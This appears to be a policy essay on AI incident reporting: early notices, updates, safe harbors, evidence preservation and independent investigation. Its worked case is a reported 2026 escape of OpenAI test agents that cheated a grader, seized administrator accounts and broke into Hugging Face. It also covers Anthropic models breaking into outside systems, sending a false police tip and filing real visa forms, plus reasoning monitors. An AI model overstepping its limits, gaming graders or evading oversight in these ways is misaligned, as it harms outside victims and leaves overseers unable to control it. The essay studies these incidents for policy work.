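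Two more rules would make a reasonable-belief trigger harder to delay. The law should count everything the company's employees collectively know, so that a company doesn't get more time because its teams don't talk to each other. On July 5, OpenAI's incident leaders still didn't understand the agents' message board, which their own responders had found eight days earlier. The law could also start the window automatically if staff can't rule out a breach of controls within 24 hours of an alert. Under that rule, the June 27 alert would have started the window on June 28, 13 days before Hugging Face lost any data.

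As another safeguard against delay, the New York State Senate's text lets members of the public report a critical safety incident, so a victim could file before the developer does. The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

### Put in what someone can act on

A CISA playbook encourages AI companies to voluntarily share "actionable incident information." "Actionable" is a good standard for an early notice. Every item should help the recipient decide whom to call, what to block or how urgently to respond, and everything else can wait for the complete report. New York's four required items don't separate actionable information from the rest.

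| Information | When the recipient needs it | Required in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | Early | Yes |
| Short description | Early | Yes |
| Whether the harm is continuing | Early | No |
| Known or possible victims | Early | No |
| What the developer has done to stop it | Early | No |
| What others can look for or switch off | Early, in private | No |
| A phone number that someone answers at night | Early | No |
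| What the developer doesn't know yet | Early | No |
| Time of the next update | Early | No |
| Whether the incident involved internal use of a model | Early if known | Yes |
| Why the event qualifies under the law | Later | Yes |
| Cause, full extent and failed safeguards | Later | No |
| Corrective measures and when they took effect | Later | No |

A developer in New York can thus file a valid report that omits a phone number and doesn't mention that the agents are still running. The report must explain why the event qualifies, which is the item most likely to delay filing while lawyers discuss it. The statute requires a reporting mechanism that "includes" the four items, so the state could probably add a few fields without new legislation.

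Article 73(5) of the EU AI Act is more flexible because it allows an incomplete initial report. But the European Commission's text doesn't specify minimum content for the initial report or a deadline for the complete one. A provider could send two vague sentences and take months to complete the report, though the authority can always ask questions.

The proposed CIRCIA rule for US critical infrastructure would require too much in the first report. National Law Review reports that a company would have to describe its security defenses, list technical traces of the attack and include a description or sample of any malicious software. The traces are worth sending early because other companies can search for them, but the description of the defenses could wait. CISA's voluntary form now also collects details about attackers' methods based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hacking techniques,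 according to Mascellino. An AI developer could use the same catalog to describe what its agents did to a victim's network. The developer would need to explain in its own words why the agents did it, and that explanation belongs in the complete report.

The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover the complete report more fully than any of the state laws. According to Hoefer, they call on developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, analyze the root cause and write an after-action report. Only the preservation of evidence has to start in the first hour, because restarting a server can destroy records needed for the other steps.

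Some of the practices would also speed up an early notice. A developer should agree on criteria and severity scores in advance, rehearse its reporting in drills, and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to it. Such a channel would have helped the moderators of the German wiki, who spent weeks deleting pages written by OpenAI's agents. The agencies haven't settled on a common severity scale, though, so two companies could score the same event differently.

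The practices list coordination with affected parties first, then notification of the government, then public disclosure. That order also makes sense for an early notice, because a victim can usually change its passwords sooner if it is told directly than if it has to wait to hear from an official. All of this is voluntary, but the government may yet produce its own form. Hoefer reports that the White House's task force has put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag incidents to federal officials.

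### Require updates, corrections and an end

An early notice will have gaps and may contain mistakes. Because amendments are optional in New York, an error in the first version could stay in the state's files indefinitely. By contrast, CIRCIA's proposed rule would require a supplement whenever new or different information becomes available.

That may be too much for an AI incident, in which new information can arrive every hour. A workable schedule would depend on whether the harm is continuing:

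- While it continues, the developer sends an update every 24 hours, even if nothing has changed.
- After containment, the interval grows to a week and then to the four weeks that the EU's code of practice allows.
- Between updates, the developer immediately corrects anything that would change what the recipient does, such as the name of a victim or a claim that the agents have stopped.

The recipient should close the reporting file only when it agrees that the complete report explains the cause and that the fixes are in place. GovAI recommends that developers make plans to fix failures and that somebody check whether they carried them out. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which the EU's rules don't require. Such an investigation could take longer than the developer's own, so the recipient might close the reporting file while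 the independent investigation continues.

Withdrawn notices should stay on file. If OpenAI had sent a notice on June 27, the company might well have withdrawn it the same day, because the on-call staff thought the test could continue. A second notice on July 5 would then have been about the same test and software. An official who could still see the first notice would have had good reason to ask why this kept happening.

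### Arguments for and against early notice

*A proposal for an incident regime* recommends notice within 24 hours of discovery so that a government agency can coordinate an emergency response. Early contact can also give the developer facts it lacks. Willison recounts that OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only when it contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. If OpenAI had insisted on being sure before making contact, it might have waited a long time.

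Somebody other than the responders can write the early notice, particularly if the company has a template and has practiced using it. This would address critics' concern that early notice takes responders away from their work. On the evening of July 19, for example, OpenAI's staff were still stopping test runs and had not yet removed the administrator accounts that agents had created. The NRC estimates that a nuclear plant's early notice takes four hours of work. At that rate, notices for 80 incidents, roughly the number of times OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents during testing, would have taken one person 320 hours, or eight weeks. Phone calls from five authorities could distract responders more than the notice itself. Authorities could reduce the distraction by accepting the same form and sending their questions through one contact.

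A hasty notice might blame the wrong company or model. The damage could be serious if the accusation became public, and a later correction might not undo it. The best protection is for the developer to separate what it saw from what it infers, and to leave the name blank when it doesn't know who or what was responsible. Hugging Face did this on July 16, when it described an attack by an autonomous agent and said it didn't know which model the agent used.

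Early notices could also flood the recipient, as the FDA's 3,600 device reports a day show. There are few AI developers, so they should send far fewer reports, but an office with three employees could still struggle. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law (Ziosi, 2026), lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape the system for years. Better forms make sorting easier. In November, CISA revised its cyber incident form to remove duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). For AI incidents, three yes-or-no questions would let staff do much of the sorting: whether the harm is continuing, whether there is a victim outside the company, and whether anyone's life is in danger.

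Leaks are a more serious concern when the notice describes an unfixed flaw. The states' public records exemptions don't stop agencies from passing reports to one another, and each additional reader adds some risk. A developer can keep technical details out of the notice and send them separately to the people who can fix the flaw. It can also mark the notice to limit who may pass it on. The October practices are marked TLP:CLEAR, which lets anyone share them, but the same labeling system has stricter levels for sensitive material.

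### Protect candid early reports

The objection most likely to stop companies from reporting is that a notice could become evidence against them. An engineer's guess in the first few hours could sound like an admission a year later. In Illinois, developers file directly with the attorney general, and New York's office must consider forwarding reports to that state's attorney general. New York's reporting section doesn't restrict the use of these reports in court.

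The size of the risk is unclear. Fischer and Presta note that the main US computer crime law requires proof that the attacker gained access intentionally, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. Civil cases are different. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites what the company allegedly told the attorney general's office, and other companies' lawyers have probably noticed this.

The safe harbor that GovAI proposes testing could, for example, prevent courts and authorities from using an early notice or its updates as evidence of fault if the company files on time, preserves its logs and corrects mistakes promptly. A company that knowingly sent false information would lose the protection. The protection should cover only the notice and its updates, so a victim could still sue, obtain the logs and question the engineers, and an authority could still use the time of filing to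 prove that a report was late.

If victims couldn't use an early notice as evidence, they would have to spend more to reconstruct what the company knew and when, because the notice is often the clearest record of it. A state's safe harbor also might not bind courts elsewhere or a regulator in Europe. A pilot seems the right approach, because nobody knows whether the protection would shorten the time between detection and notice. If it didn't, victims would have given up evidence without any benefit.

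### A sample notice for July 19, 2026

The following notice uses only what OpenAI appears to have known at 20:00 UTC (1 p.m. in San Francisco) on July 19. OpenAI compiled its table of events later, so the notice leaves out entries that responders may not have discovered yet, such as the 956 secrets that agents read that afternoon.

> Early notice, July 19, 2026, 20:00 UTC
>
> At 12:03 UTC today, our security monitoring flagged unusual account activity in an internal research system. We believe AI agents in a hacking test caused it.
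>
> Status: not contained. We began stopping the test at 17:37 UTC.
>
> Possible victims: we don't know whether the agents have reached anyone outside OpenAI.
>
> Possible link: on July 5, we found that agents had taken administrator control of the same software.
>
> Unknown: when this began, how the agents got in, and what they took.
>
> Request: please tell us about any unexplained break-in by automated agents since July 5.
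>
> Contact: duty officer, [24-hour phone number].
>
> Next update: July 20, 20:00 UTC, or immediately if we find an outside victim.

The notice is about 120 words long and lacks the most important fact, that the agents had broken into Hugging Face more than a week earlier. An update the next day could have added it.

| Point | Notice of July 19 | Update of July 20 | Known later |
|---|---|---|---|
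| Outside victims | Unknown | Hugging Face, probably in the break-in it disclosed on July 16 | Agents had used accounts on four outside services |
| Containment | Not contained | Test blocked from running; 22 administrator accounts removed | OpenAI shut down the last related model on July 29 |
| When it began | Unknown | Before July 16 | Agents were back on the internet on July 8 and had data from Hugging Face on July 11 |
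| What the agents took | Unknown | Hugging Face credentials | Source code, private data and OpenAI's own secrets |
| Link to July 5 | Possible | Still open | Mostly misleading |

The update should begin with the most important correction: "Our agents probably caused the break-in that Hugging Face disclosed on July 16." It should then give the evidence, which is the matching credentials and the OpenAI address that Hugging Face had found. It should say "probably" because on July 20 OpenAI had strong evidence but had not fully reconstructed what happened.

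Other discoveries took longer than a day. The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026) reported the four outside accounts on July 30, so a developer that treated the July 20 update as its last would have left several organizations out of its reporting.

The line about July 5 is the notice's one real mistake, because it could have led an official to concentrate on the wrong break-in. OpenAI had already blocked the weakness that agents used in the July 5 takeover. On July 19, some agents regained administrator rights with key material left over from more recent activity, apparently the theft of a signing key on July 13, and others exploited a newly published flaw in the operating system. Even so, the line seems worth including with the word "possible", because it would have told the official that the July 19 takeover was at least the second in two weeks.

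The request might have been the most useful part of the notice. Hugging Face had announced three days earlier that an unknown autonomous agent had attacked it, and an official who remembered the announcement could have connected the two cases that evening. This would have saved a day at most, since OpenAI made the connection itself on July 20. A more confident notice saying there was no sign of harm to outsiders would have been worse, because it would have given the official a reason to stop looking, even though it was accurate as far as OpenAI's responders knew.

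### Measure whether the arrangement works

Four figures would show whether early notices arrive in time and whether anyone uses them.

**Detection to notice** should be measured from the first alert, because a company can move the legal trigger more easily than an alert's timestamp. For the sample notice, it is 7 hours and 57 minutes. A regulator should publish the slowest cases along with the median, since a few very late reports can account for most of the harm.

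**Notice to first outside action** measures how quickly the recipient acts on a notice. An action could be a warning to a likely victim, an order to switch something off, or a question that leads the developer to change its response. An automatic acknowledgment shouldn't count. The regulator also has to record when nobody acted, because an average that leaves out those notices would make an office that ignores notices look fast.

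**The share corrected** should count additions and reversals separately. In the sample, naming Hugging Face is an addition, and dropping the link to July 5 is a reversal. Many additions are a good sign, because they mean companies report before they know everything. If companies often reverse what they reported, they are guessing too much.

**The share of notices that companies withdraw** helps to set the trigger. If they never withdraw one, they are probably waiting until they are certain, and if they withdraw most of them, the trigger is probably too low. With so few developers, the figure will be imprecise for years. For example, if a state received 20 notices and companies withdrew 5, the rate would be 25%, but the long-run rate could plausibly be from 9% to 49%. California, New York, Illinois and the EU would learn more by pooling their counts after removing duplicates.

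All four figures depend on dates that the law may not require developers to report. New York's required items include the date of the incident but not the time when the developer detected it or formed a reasonable belief that it had occurred. From those items alone, the state couldn't calculate the time from detection to notice or tell whether a report had met the 72-hour deadline. Adding fields for those two times to the form would fix this. If the law also specified which data developers must preserve, as GovAI recommends, an auditor could compare the reported times with the original alerts.

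## Use a report that arrives after containment

The break-in at Hugging Face had been over for about a week when OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. Nothing OpenAI reported after that could limit the break-in, but other people could still use the information to replace stolen credentials, fix software, look for similar incidents and work out why the agents had behaved as they did. Some of this work can be done months or years later if the evidence survives.

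### Find other victims and close the same weakness

A late report can protect other victims until they have replaced the stolen credentials and patched the flaws the attacker used. OpenAI kept searching after July 20 and found that its agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). In the most notable case, OpenAI reports, the agents used a customer's account at an unnamed company from July 9 to July 13 to store credentials and attack code. The agents had stopped by the time OpenAI discovered this, but the account's password was still worth replacing because they had found it on the open internet, where others could have found it too.

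The software flaws mattered to far more people. The agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, a JFrog program that distributes software packages inside a company's network. OpenAI had told JFrog about one flaw on July 6. After the break-in, OpenAI reported the others its agents had exploited and helped JFrog reproduce them and test the patches. By July 29, JFrog had confirmed a fix for the flaw that let the agents out, according to Fortune (2026). That was three weeks after the agents first used the flaw, too late for Hugging Face but possibly in time for other companies that run Artifactory.

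A developer's report can also help the first victim. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it was still checking whether the attacker had reached its partners' or customers' data, according to The Record. OpenAI had information about what the agents did and contributed to Hugging Face's review. It also added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which should make safety filters less likely to block Hugging Face's investigators next time.

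Some harm lasts until someone corrects a record. In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip during a test on randomly selected websites, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The model posed as someone who might know about the case. A tip like that can mislead detectives for as long as they believe it. The police were right to complain about the delay, but a warning in October was still much better than none.

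### Search old records for similar incidents

The best evidence that a late report can work is Anthropic's response to OpenAI's disclosure on July 21. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own records on July 23. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24, it had reviewed enough of 141,006 test runs to find three break-ins at outside organizations. It notified the organizations on July 27 and the public on July 30.

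The oldest break-ins dated from April, so they were at least 85 days old. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before it published, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used. PyPI's automatic defenses removed the package after about an hour, but the company had no reason to replace the stolen credentials until Anthropic contacted it.

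The first search was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while staff were gathering transcripts for METR, they came across some that the search had missed. These contained a fourth break-in, from January, which was at least six months old. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. (Since Claude did the reviewing, it may have overlooked some of its own misbehavior.)

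OpenAI also searched its past runs and found the Medicare breach that way. Meta and Google have also disclosed break-ins by their models, but it is unclear whether the July disclosures led either to search old records.

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed some less serious behavior. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies, and Anthropic notified all of those agencies.

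The 20 visa applications were among the incidents it disclosed that week. Hoefer writes that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted incomplete applications there. It filed one in May and 19 in August, according to Curi and colleagues.

The August dates are awkward for Anthropic because the company had written on July 30 that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. It applied that lesson to its hacking tests, but another test could still reach a live government website in August. By October 11, Anthropic had cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). It isn't clear that OpenAI's July disclosure had anything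 to do with these later discoveries. Anthropic presents the October account as part of a general effort to publish more about its models' behavior.

A developer can do this kind of search as long as it keeps the transcripts. Anthropic says it generally stores them for benchmark tests, which is why in August it could still find a break-in from January.

### Find the causes

An investigation into causes is useful until the same failure happens again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four habits of the agents: cheating to get a better score, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

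OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had not been running such monitors on the hacking tests, but it now requires them for training and testing its more capable models whenever they can use tools. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this works, OpenAI will detect incidents sooner, which no reporting deadline can achieve. The estimate of more than a day's warning may be too favorable, though, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident.

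METR's investigation with Redwood Research found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic grader worked. Early coverage had reported that they broke in to steal the test's answers. But METR found that within four hours the agents had worked out a cheat that would produce the right answer to any task. They had read a paper about the test and wrongly believed that the grader would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking Hugging Face.

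The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. A developer should hide the answers better if agents break in to steal them, but if agents break in because they're stuck on impossible tasks and worried about a grader, it should remove those tasks and give agents an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI is now rewarding models for recognizing broken tasks. Its report drew on METR's work and appeared on the same day, so it's unclear exactly how much of this understanding came from METR.

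METR had much less access than it thinks a full investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR asks for.

| What METR wants for a full investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
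| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Ability to search the training data | None, since the origin of the behavior in training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site, in three visits |

The largest gap in METR's investigation is the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore couldn't test whether the model would have done something worse in other circumstances, and the agreed questions didn't cover that. The questions also excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, so METR couldn't examine why the warnings in May and June had so little effect, which may be the most important question for anyone designing a reporting rule.

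OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report and allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgment calls while editing. The AI agents that did most of METR's reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled it.

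OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit by METR, for which it selected about 285 transcripts. METR came back twice, saw about a thousand more and revised its report substantially. Until the third visit, for example, it thought the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a phase of a project, when it was the name of an agent. If METR's report had been due 15 days after OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face, it would have come before the second and third visits.

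### Hold companies to account

A late report is less of a problem for accountability than for stopping the damage. California sued OpenAI in November, four months after the break-in. But without legal powers to demand more, disclosure may not get outsiders the answers they want. Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic on August 10 about the incidents it had disclosed in July, and the company replied on August 24. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he asked for and had not fully answered most of his questions. One question was how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized environments in the past year.

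The public will learn about the reports that states receive mainly through annual summaries. *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires California's Office of Emergency Services to send its first summary to the legislature by January 1, 2027. New York's summaries start a year later. Under the New York State Senate's text, they will contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the state has reviewed and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

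These summaries will support very few statistical conclusions, because so few developers have to report. If California received no reports in a year, the long-run average could still plausibly be as high as three a year, even if every company had complied. A rise from two reports one year to five the next would be weak evidence of a real increase, since a difference that large would appear by chance about 45% of the time. The count would have to rise from two to 10 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

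Anonymity also prevents readers from comparing developers or telling whether California and New York are counting the same incident twice. Readers can't calculate an incident rate either, because the laws don't require companies to report how many agents they ran. Wei and Heim list testing safety measures and pricing insurance among the uses of incident data, and Hoefer hopes that collected reports will show which control failures recur. These uses would require information about causes and safeguards, which developers don't have to include in their state reports. Giving approved researchers confidential access to the full reports would help more.

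Legislators could still learn from the summaries that a law isn't working. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed break-ins by their models in 2026. If California's first summary contains no incidents, that would be good evidence that the state's threshold excludes the events people are most worried about. New York's summary must include any changes to the law that the office recommends, so it would be a natural place to raise such a problem.

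### What delay destroys

All of these uses depend on evidence, and some of it disappears long before a complete report is due.

| Evidence | How it disappears | How to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and logs | Restarts wipe recent activity, and agents may alter the rest | Copy them to a system that agents can't reach |
| Compromised servers | Responders rebuild them | Copy the storage first |
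| Files on other companies' services | The host or the attacker deletes them | Download them before asking for their removal |
| The model | Staff keep training it or delete old versions | Freeze the exact version, with its instructions and tools |
| Staff's memories | They fade, or change as people learn how things turned out | Interview people within days |

Containment can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, it cleared the agents' message board from the working system, but the responders had already preserved the old storage. On July 20, they also saved the files they removed from another company's service, where agents had left them. OpenAI used the Hugging Face credentials in those files to identify whose agents had broken in. If the responders had deleted the files without saving them, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

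A model needs the same care. OpenAI had locked down the research model's weights by July 23, so somebody could in principle still rerun the tests and see whether the behavior returns. That would be impossible if the company had deleted that version or kept only a later one. The tests would also need the same instructions, tools and surrounding software, because these affect the model's behavior too.

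Memories are the hardest evidence to preserve. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the hacking test could continue, and the company's report doesn't explain why. An interview the next day could have recorded what they knew and considered. By August, they knew the test had ended in a break-in, and it's hard to remember a decision accurately after learning it went badly.

A late report does much less harm once the evidence has been preserved. Anthropic published its analysis of the January break-in in September, more than seven months later, and the transcripts still showed what had gone wrong. So a law could reasonably give a developer months to write the complete report but only hours to start preserving evidence. An early notice could trigger the duty to preserve evidence, even if the office receiving it couldn't stop the harm.

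### GovAI's proposals

In September 2026, GovAI argued that current rules do too little to ensure that developers report incidents, that outsiders can investigate them, and that the lessons are shared. Besides liability protection and better attribution, it recommended that laws cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wanted lawmakers to specify what data developers must preserve, require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events, and ensure that the rest of the industry receives the lessons.

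There are many near misses and minor incidents. The Decoder reports that in May 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, METR had already documented 44 cases at large AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It is difficult to decide what to count. If every sign of unexpected internet access counted as a near miss, Anthropic's scan of its transcripts could have produced 9.2 million reports.

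Even with a sensible definition, requiring a complete report for every near miss could take a lot of time. At the NRC's estimate of 80 hours per written report, 80 incidents would take 6,400 hours, or more than three years of one person's work. A short form for most near misses, with a complete report only when the authority asks for one, would take far less time. The forms should stay confidential at first, because a near miss often reveals a weakness that nobody has exploited yet.

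The proposal on preserved data seems the easiest to defend. METR describes most of the transcripts it used as very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If each had 5 million tokens, at 4 bytes per token, all 1,300 would take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Storing 481 million transcripts of that length would take about 10 petabytes and cost very roughly $2 million a year in the cloud, but most of the 481 million are probably much shorter.

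Privacy and security are better objections to keeping records than cost. Customers' conversations contain personal information, and the transcripts of a break-in may contain working passwords and attack code. A rule could therefore require developers to keep records from training and testing for at least a year, but to keep customers' conversations only after an alert. Ninety days would be too short, because the records of Anthropic's January break-in would have been deleted before anyone looked for it.

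Independent investigation costs more, though METR's work at OpenAI suggests that a limited version is affordable. Three people spent six days on site and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. A full investigation would take far longer and require access to training data, which developers guard closely. Investigators could see this data in confidence and publish only their conclusions, much as METR did.

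It matters more who decides what the investigation covers. OpenAI and METR agreed on a scope that left out OpenAI's own response. If a law required an investigation but let the company choose the scope, the result could be just as incomplete. The authority should set the scope and ideally pay the investigators, since METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies it investigates. Few organizations can do this work, so lawmakers would have to require investigations only in the most serious cases.

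Developers already have a way to share lessons. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It covers only risks to national security and public safety, and the institute found it unclear how the companies use it. The companies may hesitate to tell competitors how their models and security systems work. Some victims also want secrecy, and Anthropic left the affected organizations out of its October account partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

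But a lesson can be useful without including any secrets. In July, Anthropic needed to know little more than that another company's agents had escaped from a test onto the internet, and it found three break-ins of its own within three days. All four of its break-ins happened in tests built by an outside company, Irregular, and each time a misconfiguration had left the test connected to the internet. Other developers that use Irregular's tests could check for the same mistake without learning anything about how Claude works.
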